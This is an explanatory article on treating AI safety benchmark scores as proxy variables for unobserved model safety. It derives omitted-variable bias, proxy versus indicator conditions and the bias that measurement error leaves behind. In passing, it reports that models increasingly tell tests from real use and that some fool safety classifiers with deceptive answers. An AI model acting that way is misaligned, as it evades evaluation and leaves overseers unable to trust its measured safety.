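# Benchmark scores as proxy variables for unmeasured AI safety

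## How unmeasured safety biases comparisons of deployment harm

A proxy variable is an observed quantity that an analyst puts into a statistical model in place of one that nobody can observe. In the standard example from labour economics, a researcher estimating how a year of schooling affects wages cannot observe people's ability, so they use IQ scores instead. In AI safety, the unobserved quantity is how safe an AI model really is, and the usual proxy is its score on a safety benchmark.

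The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A safety benchmark might send every model the same list of harmful requests and count the refusals. The benchmark score (z) is scaled so that higher means safer. Deployment harm (y) is the harm, or the rate of harmful behaviour, that a model produces once it is in operational use. Latent safety (s) is the model's real disposition to behave safely in use. It is latent because people can only infer it from other things, such as test results or incidents. Treating it as a single number is a simplification that makes it easier to see how the bias arises.

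### Comparing harm between deployed systems

Many questions about AI risk compare harms. One is whether agents that act on their own cause more damage than assistants that wait for approval. Another is whether giving a model a web browser and a payment account makes it more dangerous, and by how much. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a 2026 framework paper, predicts that harm is more likely in more automated systems. It lists the data a credible test would need: more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from low-automation systems, automation levels coded by experts, losses in money or another common unit, and a count of all the deployments from which the incidents come. The list does not include a measure of how safe the underlying models are.

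Existing incident data fall well short of this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares 695 incidents at low and high autonomy, but draws no inference from the difference in counts because the collection contains only publicly documented incidents. Chen, Mylius and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue more generally that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report their failures. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because mandatory reporting lets analysts calculate incident rates per distance travelled.

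Even a tidy-looking gradient can come from something other than autonomy. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts its records by how autonomous the system was and by whether the bad outcome was realized or only shown to be possible. In its main set of records, 7 of the 83 about assistants describe a realized outcome (8%), against 32 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents (54%). But 76 of the 83 assistant records are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never involve a realized outcome, while most records about fully autonomous agents are incidents in the wild or safety failures. When the registry's authors gave every autonomy level the same mix of record types, using their full catalogue, the shares came out at 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% from assistants up to fully autonomous agents. The gradient had mostly gone. (They warn that some of the groups hold only one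 or two records, so the flat line is not a finding either.)

A cataloguer can note a record's type, and an analyst can then adjust for it, but latent safety can't be recorded in this way.

### The omitted-variable formula

A regression fits a straight-line relation between an outcome and one or more observed factors, called regressors. The coefficient on a regressor is the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in that regressor while the other regressors in the equation stay fixed. Suppose that harm follows

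y = β1·x + γ·s + u

where x is the regressor of interest, such as how much access to tools a developer gives a model. All variables are measured from their averages, so the equation needs no constant. β1 is the effect of x on harm at a given level of safety, which is what the analyst wants to know. γ is the effect of latent safety, and it is negative, since safer models do less harm. The term u collects every other cause of harm, and the derivation assumes that these other causes are unrelated to both x and s.

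*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, calls a regression with all the relevant variables "long" and one that leaves some out "short". An analyst who cannot see s can only run the short regression of y on x. The textbook chapter *Endogeneity and Instrumental Variable Estimation* says the omitted variable then "reappears in the equation, in the disturbance", which is everything that affects the outcome but is missing from the regression. Here the disturbance is γ·s + u. Least squares, the usual fitting method, recovers the right coefficient on x only if the disturbance is uncorrelated with x.

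What it recovers otherwise takes a few lines to work out, and Williams (2015), in *Specification Error*, starts from the same place. The slope in a regression on one variable is the covariance of that variable with the outcome, divided by the variable's own variance:

b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

Putting the true equation for y into the covariance gives

Cov(x, y) = β1·Var(x) + γ·Cov(x, s) + Cov(x, u)

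The last term is zero by assumption. Dividing the rest by Var(x) leaves

b = β1 + γ·Cov(x, s)/Var(x)

The second part is the omitted-variable bias. It equals γ, the effect of safety on harm, multiplied by Cov(x, s)/Var(x), the slope from a regression of s on x. This slope is how much safer a model is, on average, for each extra unit of x. If either factor is zero, there is no bias. For example, if a developer assigned tool access by lottery, the covariance would be zero, and the short regression would not have this bias even without a measure of safety.

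This bias is called confounding when the omitted cause of harm is also related to the regressor. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* describes confounding as a mixing or blurring of effects, in which a researcher tries to measure the effect of one factor but also measures the effect of another. The econometric chapter's example is the effect of an elite college on lifetime earnings. Ambition and ability raise both earnings and the chance of getting into an elite college, so a plain comparison of graduates overstates the college's effect.

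A larger sample does not remove the bias. The formula gives the value that the estimate approaches as the data grow, so more incidents only make an analyst more confident in the wrong number. In a regression with several regressors, a correlation between just one of them and the disturbance will usually bias the coefficients on the others too, an effect econometricians call smearing.

### A running example

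The following numbers are invented. Let x be how much tool access a developer gives a model, and let x and s both have variance 1, so that one unit of either is one standard deviation. Harm is on a log scale. Set β1 = 1 and γ = −2. One extra unit of access then multiplies the harm from a model of given safety by about 2.7, and one extra unit of safety divides harm by about 7.4. Finally, let the correlation ρ between x and s be 0.5, because developers give more access to models they think safer. With both variances equal to 1, the covariance is also 0.5, and the short regression gives

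b = 1 + (−2)(0.5)/1 = 0

Tool access looks harmless because models with more access also tend to be safer. If two groups of models differ by one unit of access, the extra access raises log harm by 1. But the group with more access is also half a unit safer on average, which lowers its log harm by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The two effects cancel exactly, so an analyst who looked only at x and y would find no relation and might advise a developer that widening access does not increase harm. If the developer then widened access by one unit for a model whose safety stayed the same, harm would rise 2.7-fold.

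The estimate is zero only because of the values chosen. At ρ = 0.75 it would be −0.5, and access would appear to protect people. At ρ = −0.25 it would be 1.5, which would exaggerate a real danger.

There is some indirect support for a positive correlation. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release to limited groups of users, and "if-then commitments", under which a developer tightens its safeguards if a model reaches some capability threshold. The Korean company Naver, for example, has a framework that restricts a system to authorised users, or holds it back, when testing identifies a risk. These practices make access depend on a judgement of risk. But they mostly concern who may use a model and how dangerous its capabilities are, rather than how many tools it gets and how it is disposed to behave, so they support the sign of ρ in the example more than its size. Competition could also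 push the correlation in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues note that it can force a trade-off between fast release and work on reducing risk, and a company in a hurry might grant wide access to a model it had barely made safe.

In a famous case from medicine, the sign did flip. A pooled analysis of observational studies, recounted in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, put the relative risk of coronary heart disease at 0.66 for women taking combined hormone replacement therapy, a one-third reduction. The Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial with over 16,000 women, then found a hazard ratio of 1.29, an increase. *Getting It Right* notes that the women taking the therapy in the earlier studies were generally leaner, smoked less and sought more medical care. This is the same kind of confounding as in the running example, with health in the place of latent safety. Confounding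 may not fully explain the conflict, since *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* traces the conflict to a different flaw, the comparison of women already established on the therapy with women who did not use it.

### Three uses of a benchmark score

The obvious way to correct this bias is to control for the benchmark score in the regression, in place of latent safety. More often, people use a safety score to forecast how much harm a model will do, or they treat the score as the outcome and call the higher-scoring model safer. An argument that a score is good enough for one of these three uses does not show that it is good enough for the others.

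Suppose that a benchmark in the running example measured latent safety without error, so that z = s.

| Use of the score | Regression | Coefficient | What the coefficient means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | harm on access and score | 1 on access | the effect of access at a given level of safety |
| Forecast | harm on score | −1.5 on score | how much less harm to expect from a model scoring one unit higher |
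| Outcome | score on access | 0.5 on access | how much safer the models with more access are |

The forecast coefficient is −1.5 rather than −2 because safer models receive more tools, and the tools add back part of the harm that safety prevents. This is not an error for a forecaster, who wants to predict harm from models as developers actually deploy them. The forecast is reliable only if the relation between score and harm also holds for the next models. If developers began to give every model the same access to tools, the slope would move to −2 and the old forecasts would be wrong, even though the benchmark had not changed. The 0.5 in the last row is also correct as a description, but it arises because safer models receive more tools, not because tools make models safer.

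Forecasting deployment harm also requires information from outside the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats a benchmark result as the probability of failure given a certain kind of request, which an analyst must combine with how often users make such requests. With a 1% failure rate, there is one failure per million total requests if one in 10,000 is of that kind, and 100 per million if one in 100 is of that kind.

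Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict real-world utility or risk. They attribute the gap to benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, the dependence of harm on real users and settings, and the many ways a system can fail that testers didn't anticipate. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) likewise finds that most evaluations give little evidence of how often models will misbehave after release, though researchers have now measured links between scores and real-world rates for some behaviours.

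When the score is the outcome, the comparison is sound only if the score has what psychometricians call construct validity, meaning that it measures safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read the single average reported by HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks, as a measurement of a model's safety, and that such scores shape procurement guidelines, yet hardly anyone audits what they measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) considers the case of a developer who picks a model for an agent by one benchmark score, and finds that three such benchmarks rank the same 18 models differently. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers a way for an organization such as a Norwegian public agency to compare candidate models when no suitable benchmark exists, but warns that the resulting score does not prove real-world safety in that agency's service.

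A control only has to absorb the differences in latent safety that go along with the regressor, a requirement that econometricians state as formal conditions on a proxy variable. It need not forecast harm well, because much of harm may come from the other causes in u, and these do not bias the estimate so long as they are unrelated to access. Its units do not matter either. The evaluation gap affects controls too, though less directly than it affects forecasts. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the scores barely reflected the difference in latent safety. If companies that build warm-sounding assistants also tend to give them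 more tools, or fewer, then a regression that includes the score will still mix the effect of the tools with the effect of the tuning.

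## The conditions for a proxy variable and what each one does

A common short definition gives a proxy variable three properties. It relates to the unobserved variable, it correlates with the disturbance, and it does not correlate with the regressors once the analyst controls for the disturbance. A benchmark score easily meets the first two if safer models score higher and do less harm, because the score then tracks latent safety and the disturbance contains γ·s. The third property matters most. It is closer to the reverse of the condition that removes confounding, although the two sound similar, and a score that has it will usually reduce the bias without removing it.

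### Wooldridge's two requirements

The usual reference for the formal conditions is a graduate textbook by the economist Jeffrey Wooldridge. Wooldridge, in *Econometric Analysis of Cross Section and Panel Data*, sets two requirements, which in the notation of the running example are

E(y | x, s, z) = E(y | x, s)

L(s | 1, x, z) = L(s | 1, z)

The first condition is redundancy. E(y | …) is the average harm among models that share the values listed after the bar, so redundancy means that among models with the same latent safety and access to tools, high and low scorers do the same harm on average. Wooldridge considers this assumption rarely controversial. In a wage equation, for example, an IQ score would add nothing if researchers knew the person's ability. He also notes that the assumption is a little stronger than a simple additive equation needs, since it is enough that z is uncorrelated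 with u, the other causes of harm.

For a safety benchmark, redundancy is mostly easy to believe, because a model's answers to test questions do not hurt anyone. But it can fail when people act on the scores. If companies stop having staff review the actions of models that score well, then of two equally safe models with equal access, the higher scorer would do more harm. Redundancy would then fail unless the analyst also had data on staff review and added it as a regressor.

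The second requirement, the proxy condition, is that access does not improve the linear prediction of safety once the score is included. L(s | …) denotes this linear projection, the best straight-line prediction of safety from the variables after the bar (the 1 stands for a constant). For example, if two models both score 80% on a benchmark but only one has a browser and a payment account, the condition implies that its wider access is no evidence that it is safer. The condition would fail if the developer had widened access because engineers saw the model behave well in ways the benchmark missed, since the access would then be evidence of safety.

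### Why the two conditions recover the effect

The derivation replaces the unobserved s with something observed. Write safety as a straight-line function of the score plus a remainder:

s = θ0 + θ1·z + r

Here θ1 is the average difference in safety between models whose scores differ by one unit, and r is the part of safety that the score misses. The remainder is uncorrelated with z by construction, since that is how a least-squares line works. The constant θ0 is zero when all variables are measured from their averages, and with raw scores it merely shifts the constant in the harm equation. In these terms the proxy condition is Cov(x, r) = 0. Substituting for s in the harm equation gives

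y = β1·x + γ·(θ1·z + r) + u

y = β1·x + γθ1·z + (γ·r + u)

The analyst can run this regression because x, z and y are all in the data. The new disturbance is γ·r + u, so least squares recovers both coefficients if the four covariances of r and u with x and z are all zero.

| Covariance | Why it is zero |
|---|---|
| x and u | the original assumption that other causes of harm are unrelated to access |
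| z and u | redundancy |
| z and r | the construction of r |
| x and r | the proxy condition |

So the coefficient on access is β1. The derivation does not require r to be small. In the running example, access and safety had a correlation of 0.5, and the regression without a score estimated the effect of access as 0, when the true effect was 1. Suppose a score with variance 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with safety and meets both conditions. Its correlation with access must then be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the regression on access and score gives exactly 1 for access. The score misses 36% of the variance in safety, but the estimate is still correct because the missing part is unrelated to which models get the tools.

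A proxy can also make an estimate more precise, because r varies less than s and the disturbance shrinks. One of Wooldridge's examples shows both benefits. He examines whether job-training grants reduced the scrap rate (the number of items per 100 that a firm has to throw away) at 54 Michigan manufacturers, 19 of which received a grant in 1988. A plain comparison gives a coefficient of 0.057 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.406, which would mean that grants slightly raised the scrap rate. When he adds the previous year's scrap rate as a proxy for the firms' unobserved productivity, the coefficient becomes −0.254, a reduction of about 22%, and the standard error drops to 0.147.

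When the proxy condition fails, access still helps to predict safety at a given score, and the projection becomes

s = π·x + θ1·z + r

The same substitution now gives a coefficient of β1 + γπ on access. Without the score, the bias was γ times the slope from a regression of s on x alone. Adding the score therefore reduces the bias only if π is closer to zero than that slope was. Wooldridge thinks an analyst can usually argue this for a reasonable proxy. Kaplan (2023), in *PhD Core Econometrics II*, calls a score with π = 0 a "perfect proxy" and warns that a really bad one can make the bias worse. A score that is correlated with access but unrelated to safety would do this. If that correlation were 0.5 in the running example, the estimated effect of access would move from 0 without the score to −0.33 with it, further from the truth.

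All of this assumes that access has the same effect at every level of safety. On a log scale, an extra unit of access would multiply harm by the same factor for a safe model as for an unsafe one, which may well be false. Giving a very safe model a payment account might add almost no harm. Wooldridge allows the effect to vary by adding the product of access and score to the regression, but the proxy condition then has to hold for the true average of safety at each score, not just for the straight-line prediction. The analyst also has to subtract the population average from the score before forming the product. Otherwise the coefficient on access is the effect for a model with a score of zero, which on a benchmark might be a model that failed every item.

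### What the coefficient on the score means

In the regression, the coefficient on the score is γθ1. In the example just given, the correlation is 0.8 and both variances are 1, so θ1 is 0.8 and the coefficient is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. If two models have the same access and one scores a unit higher, its expected harm is 1.6 lower on the log scale because it is on average 0.8 units safer.

An analyst cannot estimate γ and θ1 separately. Latent safety has no natural unit, so doubling the unit of s would halve θ1 and double γ, and the regression results would not change. Wooldridge notes that with a proxy, one cannot estimate the effect of the omitted variable itself. This does not matter if the question is about tool access, but it means that −1.6 is not the benefit of making a model safer by one unit.

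The coefficient also does not measure the benefit of raising the score. Suppose a developer trains a model on the benchmark's own questions, so that its score rises by one unit while its safety stays the same. Under redundancy, expected harm does not change, because it depends on access and safety, and z does not appear in the equation that generates harm. Reading the coefficient as the benefit of a higher score would wrongly predict about a fivefold reduction in harm (e^1.6 ≈ 5). Instead, r falls by θ1, which offsets the higher score.

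Even without such training, θ1 can change from one generation of models to the next. If a test's error has the same variance as safety does among current models, a one-unit difference in score goes with a half-unit difference in safety (θ1 = 1/2). If the variance of safety tripled in the next generation and the test's error stayed the same, θ1 would be 3/4. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, notes that researchers prefer to model how a measurement responds to the true value because they expect that relation to carry over to new settings better than the reverse relation. A coefficient on a safety score depends on the reverse relation, so an analyst should be cautious about applying it to later models.

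### The third property reverses the proxy condition

In the short definition, the score must be uncorrelated with the regressors once the analyst controls for the disturbance. The literal wording is odd, because the disturbance in the harm equation is γ·s + u, which includes much more than safety. An unsafe model under close human supervision can have the same disturbance as a safe model that nobody watches, so models with equal disturbances are not necessarily equally safe. The analyst also can't control for the disturbance, because it is unobserved. An analyst who did know it could subtract it from harm and find β1 without a proxy.

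A more charitable reading puts latent safety in the place of the disturbance. The score must then be unrelated to access among equally safe models. This is the indicator condition, and it describes a good measuring instrument, whose errors have nothing to do with who is deploying the model or how. Wooldridge writes an indicator as

z = δ0 + δ1·s + e

where the error e is uncorrelated with both s and x. He says that this assumption is "very different" from the one for a proxy. Under the proxy condition, access tells nothing more about safety once the score is known. Under the indicator condition, access tells nothing more about the score once safety is known.

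To see why the indicator condition does not do the job, solve the equation for safety, again with all variables measured from their averages:

s = z/δ1 − e/δ1

Substituting this into the harm equation adds −γe/δ1 to the disturbance. The score z also contains e, so it is correlated with the disturbance. Least squares therefore gets the coefficient on the score wrong, and because the score is correlated with access, it gets the coefficient on access wrong too. Pearl describes the same failure with a causal diagram. Safety influences both access and harm, which opens a "back-door path" between them, and controlling for a noisy measurement of safety does not close it, however large the sample. He also shows that in a linear model no transformation of the score will fix this. For instance, shrinking every score towards the average to estimate safety better only rescales the coefficient on the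 score.

The same reversal appears in Lejeune's lecture notes on measurement error, *Regression analysis with cross-sectional data*, for an observed value that equals the true value plus an error. Least squares is biased if the error is unrelated to the true value, but fine if the error is unrelated to the observed value and the other regressors. Lejeune calls the second assumption less natural, and for most measurements it is. A thermometer reading scatters around the true temperature. For the second assumption to hold, the true value has to scatter around the reading, as an oven's temperature scatters around the setting on its dial. Pearl draws a similar contrast between noisy measurements and "noisy agitators", devices that act on a quantity instead of reading it.

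The running example shows how much the choice matters. Each score in the table below has a correlation of 0.8 with safety and meets the redundancy condition. For the literal reading, let u have a variance of 4, so that safety accounts for half the variance in the disturbance.

| Condition the score meets | Correlation of score with access | Estimated effect of access (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy condition | 0.625 | 1 |
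| Indicator condition | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Literal third property | 0.2 | 0.29 |

A validation study that reported only how well each score tracks safety would rate all three equally.

Researchers use the word "proxy" in different ways. Wooldridge warns that although everyone who uses the term assumes redundancy, some don't assume the proxy condition, which his definition also requires. In biostatistics, the word commonly covers noisy measurements of a confounder, as in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016). Lejeune observes that applied researchers very often call a variable a proxy without checking any formal condition. He doesn't object, provided that they are clear about the purpose of the analysis.

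### A score can rarely meet both conditions

A short proof shows that, when the relations are linear, a benchmark can be both a proxy and an indicator in only two special cases. Let ρxs be the correlation between access and safety, ρxz between access and score, and ρsz between safety and score, and let every variable have a variance of 1.

Under the proxy condition, s = ρsz·z + r with r unrelated to x. Taking the covariance of each side with x gives

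ρxs = ρxz·ρsz

Under the indicator condition, z = ρsz·s + e with e unrelated to x, and the same step gives

ρxz = ρxs·ρsz

Now put the second equation into the first:

ρxs = ρxs·ρsz², or ρxs·(1 − ρsz²) = 0

A score can meet both conditions only if access is unrelated to safety (ρxs = 0), so that there was no confounding to remove, or if the score measures safety perfectly (ρsz² = 1). An imperfect score in a confounded comparison can therefore meet at most one condition.

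The first equation also implies that if there is confounding, so that ρxs is not zero, a score that meets the proxy condition must be correlated with safety. Otherwise the right-hand side would be zero. The first property in the short definition therefore follows from the proxy condition, and the second follows from the proxy condition and redundancy together. Redundancy does not follow from any of the three properties, so the short definition omits it.

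The result extends to nonlinear relationships, with one more exception. The general version is called the intersection property. If access is independent of safety given the score, and independent of the score given safety, then access is independent of both together. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, notes that the property holds whenever the joint probability density is positive everywhere, meaning that no combination of values is impossible. He then constructs a case in which it fails. In the running example, this would mean that models fall into two widely separated bands, safe and unsafe. The score is noisy, but never so noisy that a model's band is unclear from its score, and access depends only on the band. Within a band, access is independent of both safety and the score, so both conditions hold even though the score is imperfect and the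 confounding is real. An analyst could remove the confounding by controlling for the band. Controlling linearly for the raw score would still leave some bias, as the proof for correlations requires.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys such exceptions and gives a simple check for discrete variables. The check links a level of safety to a score whenever the two can occur together, and the property holds if these links form a single connected network. When safety, the score and access each take only two values, the only exceptions are cases in which passing or failing the test reveals exactly whether the model is safe. Real benchmarks are unlikely to be exceptions, because an unsafe model can pass a finite set of questions by luck and a safe one can fail it, which is enough to connect the network.

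### The dispute over IQ

Textbooks use IQ to teach the proxy method, though there is a good case that IQ fails the proxy condition. Wooldridge regresses the logarithm of wages for 935 working men on schooling, experience, time with the current employer, marital status, race and where they live. He finds that each extra year of schooling is associated with about 6.5% higher wages. When he adds IQ, the figure falls to about 5.4%, as we would expect if abler men stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway. IQ explains only one additional percentage point of the variation in wages, so a control can noticeably change an estimate while barely improving the forecast.

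Wooldridge acknowledges that he is assuming IQ meets the proxy condition. De Luna, Fowler and Johansson (2016) object to this assumption in *Proxy variables and nonparametric identification of causal effects*. They argue that IQ would be a proxy if schooling depended on the IQ score itself plus unrelated factors. But they consider it more realistic that schooling depends on ability, which the IQ test measures with some error. In that case IQ is an indicator, and controlling for it may leave bias.

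Both readings predict a drop, so the fall from 6.5% to 5.4% can't show which is right. They differ on whether adding IQ removes all of the bias or only part of it. Later in the same book, Wooldridge tries the other reading. He treats IQ as an indicator and uses a second test, of knowledge about the world of work, to correct for its error. The estimated return to schooling falls to 2.5%, or to 1.7% if the two tests swap roles. Both estimates are less than half of 5.4%, but they are imprecise. The 2.5% estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.8% to 5.8%, which includes 5.4%. Wooldridge finds the estimates surprisingly small and suggests that the errors in the two tests may be correlated with each other or with the other regressors.

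De Luna and colleagues seem to have the better argument about what IQ is. Few people decide how long to stay in school based on their IQ score. Their argument would be weaker in a school system that admits pupils by test score, because schooling there depends partly on a score, though usually not the one in the researcher's data.

### Which of the two a benchmark score resembles

A benchmark score looks like an indicator because of how it is produced. Testers put the same questions to every model, and each model's disposition shapes its answers. Luck, the choice of questions and grading mistakes then add error. The score therefore depends on safety plus noise, just as an IQ score depends on ability plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to how much access a model later gets, the indicator condition holds and, by the proof above, the proxy condition fails.

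But the question that de Luna and colleagues put to IQ is about the regressor, and it has to be asked separately of each set of data. Suppose that access depends on both the score and safety itself:

x = a·z + b·s + w

where w is unrelated to either. The weight a is how far the people granting access go by the published score. The weight b is how far they go by safety as they know it from other sources, such as their own trials or months of use by their staff. The covariance between access and the part of safety that the score misses is then b·Var(r), so for an imperfect score the proxy condition holds only if b = 0. In the same way, the covariance between access and the error in the score is a·Var(e), so the indicator condition holds only if a = 0.

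If a small firm picks a model for its agent by a single benchmark score and knows nothing else about the model, b is close to 0. In a data set of such firms, the score could be a nearly perfect proxy even if the benchmark were a mediocre test. A company that built the model will have seen far more of its behaviour than any benchmark records, so b is likely to be well above 0. If the company also gives some weight to the published score, both weights are positive and neither condition holds. Even if the score is equally accurate for both groups, controlling for it can therefore remove the confounding in a comparison of buyers but leave some of it in a comparison of developers.

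*Barren proxies* (2013), a short blog post on medical statistics, gives a reason not to care much about the distinction. It replies to Pearl's warning about controlling for a variable that is only an effect of the confounder by pointing out that nearly every measurement in medicine is of this kind. The particles caught on an air-pollution filter can no longer enter anyone's lungs, and the drop of blood in a glucose meter never goes back into the body. Researchers control for such measurements all the time, and the post argues that their reliability is what matters. The proof is consistent with that, since the two conditions converge as ρsz² approaches 1. The post adds that the link between the true value and the measurement should hold under intervention, not only in passively collected data. A glucose meter meets that standard because a treatment that lowers a patient's blood glucose also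 lowers the reading. A safety benchmark would meet it if changes that make a model safer in use also raised its score, and changes that don't affect its safety left the score the same.

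## What measurement error in the score does to the estimate

A score that meets the indicator condition leaves some confounding behind, and how much depends mainly on its reliability (λ), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in latent safety. Write the score as

z = s + e

where the error e is unrelated to safety, to access and to the other causes of harm. Then λ = Var(s)/(Var(s) + Var(e)). This is the square of the correlation between score and safety, so a score with a correlation of 0.8 has a reliability of only 0.64.

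### The share of the bias that survives

Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019), in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, work out what this kind of error does to a regression. The first step is to split safety into a part that access predicts and a part that it does not:

s = δ·x + v

Here δ is the slope from a regression of safety on access, and v is unrelated to access. The bias without any score is γδ, as before. Once access is in the regression, the score can only contribute the variation that access does not predict, which is v + e. Its coefficient is the covariance of harm with v + e, divided by the variance of v + e:

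c = γ·Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

A perfect score would have Var(e) = 0 and a coefficient of γ. Noise pulls the coefficient towards zero, so the regression credits safety with too little of the difference in harm and corrects the access coefficient by too little. The correction is cδ, and subtracting it from β1 + γδ gives

b = β1 + γδ · Var(e) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

The last fraction is the share of the original bias that survives. If Var(s) = 1, then Var(v) = 1 − ρ² and Var(e) = (1 − λ)/λ, and the fraction becomes

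(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

In the running example ρ is 0.5, so a score with λ = 0.8 leaves 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the bias. The true effect of access is 1. The regression without a score estimates it as 0, a bias of −1, and adding the score brings the estimate to 0.75.

| Reliability (λ) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76% | 80% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 57% | 70% | 84% |
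| 0.8 | 21% | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 13% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 7% | 11% | 22% |

Whenever there is confounding, the share of the bias that survives is larger than 1 − λ, so a score with a reliability of 0.8 leaves more than 20% of it. This is because safety varies less among models with the same access than among models in general, while the error varies just as much, which makes the score less reliable in the comparison the regression makes. The surviving share grows as ρ rises, so the same score removes the smallest share of the bias where the bias is largest. With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the estimated effect of access would be −0.02, and an analyst who had controlled for a fairly good score would still conclude that access does nothing. Reducing the surviving share to 10% at ρ = 0.5 would require a reliability of about 0.92.

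A larger sample does not remove the surviving bias either. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the link between sales and deaths disappeared. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, the link stayed statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations, although the false-positive rate should be 5%. In a setting with much weaker correlations (0.2) but 30,000 observations, the false-positive rate was 25% even when both the predictor and the control had a reliability of 0.8. In the running example, if access had no effect, the estimate from a regression with λ = 0.8 would converge to −0.25 as the sample grew,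 falsely suggesting that wider access protects people.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the error is just luck in which questions a test contains and how a model happens to answer them. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the average model passes 67% of them, and the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating each item as an independent draw, the variance from sampling is 0.67 × 0.33/400 ≈ 0.00055. The variance in true pass rates is 0.05² = 0.0025. Reliability is then

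λ = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00055) ≈ 0.82

This is slightly pessimistic if every model answers the same items, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect the comparison. But it includes only one source of error. The table below starts from this benchmark and changes one thing at a time, using invented inputs throughout.

| Benchmark | λ | Bias surviving at ρ = 0.5 |
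|---|---|---|
| 400 items, average pass rate 67%, true spread 5 points | 0.82 | 23% |
| The grader gets a random 10% of answers wrong | 0.73 | 33% |
| The grader's leniency varies between models by 3 points | 0.63 | 44% |
| Nearly saturated: average pass rate 97%, true spread 1 point | 0.58 | 49% |

Random grading mistakes reduce the differences between models' scores. A grader that gets 10% of answers wrong in each direction shrinks a true spread of 5 points to an observed spread of 4, while sampling error stays about the same. More items would reduce the sampling error but do little about a grader that is consistently more lenient with some models than with others. In the third row, reliability could not exceed 0.74 even with an infinitely long test.

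This third kind of error is a real concern because safety benchmarks often use another language model as the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that such judges put style, such as politeness and formatting, ahead of factual correctness or safety. It also cites work on models that fool safety classifiers with deceptive answers that sound harmful. If models with a polished style also tended to get more tools, the error would depend on access, and the formula for the remaining bias would no longer apply.

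Saturation, where nearly every model passes nearly every item, makes the score less reliable because it shrinks the differences between models faster than it shrinks the sampling noise. The error also stops being independent of safety, since a model at the ceiling can only be scored too low.

The number of items in a benchmark is at best a rough guide to the measurement error in its score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses 192 models' answers to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to fit a statistical model in which items differ in difficulty and in how well they distinguish between models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items, chosen one at a time to suit the model under test, were enough to recover the full score, so most items in those benchmarks add little. But any error in the full benchmark as a measure of safety carries over to the short version.

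In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.251 for a composite of the four, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. If we read this as λ, with ρ = 0.5, about 80% of the bias would remain after adjusting for the composite, and the interval gives a range of 16% to 100%. Six models are too few for a precise estimate. The coefficient also treats disagreement between benchmarks as error, which is right for someone who wants one number for "safety" but too strict for someone who only cares about, say, social bias. Still, the result doesn't support assuming a reliability of 0.8.

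Gringras also finds that switching questions from multiple-choice to open-ended, and changing the scoring method to match, raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on a social bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If the shift is the same for every model, it only changes the average score. But an analyst who combines published scores from companies that used different formats would add an error of this size to true differences that may be no larger than 5 points.

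### Whether a poor proxy is better than none

The surviving share of the bias is never more than 1, so under these assumptions even a very noisy score removes some of the bias, as long as it has some reliability. Bennett McCallum and Wickens (1972) showed this in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, summarises their advice as always using the proxy, even a poor one, if the aim is to minimise bias in large samples. Bollinger and Minier (2015), in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*, extend the result to several noisy measurements of the same thing. They show that including all of them gives the least bias in the coefficients on the accurately measured regressors, and that dropping some can only leave more bias in the same direction.

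Ransom is more pessimistic in his lecture slides, *Factor Models*. He says that proxies usually fail the proxy condition, so a researcher seems to face a choice between omitted-variable bias and attenuation bias, the shrinking of a coefficient by measurement error. For someone interested in the coefficient on access, the choice is easy, because including the score removes some of the omitted-variable bias from that coefficient. Measurement error shrinks the coefficient on the score, which leaves the rest of the bias in place.

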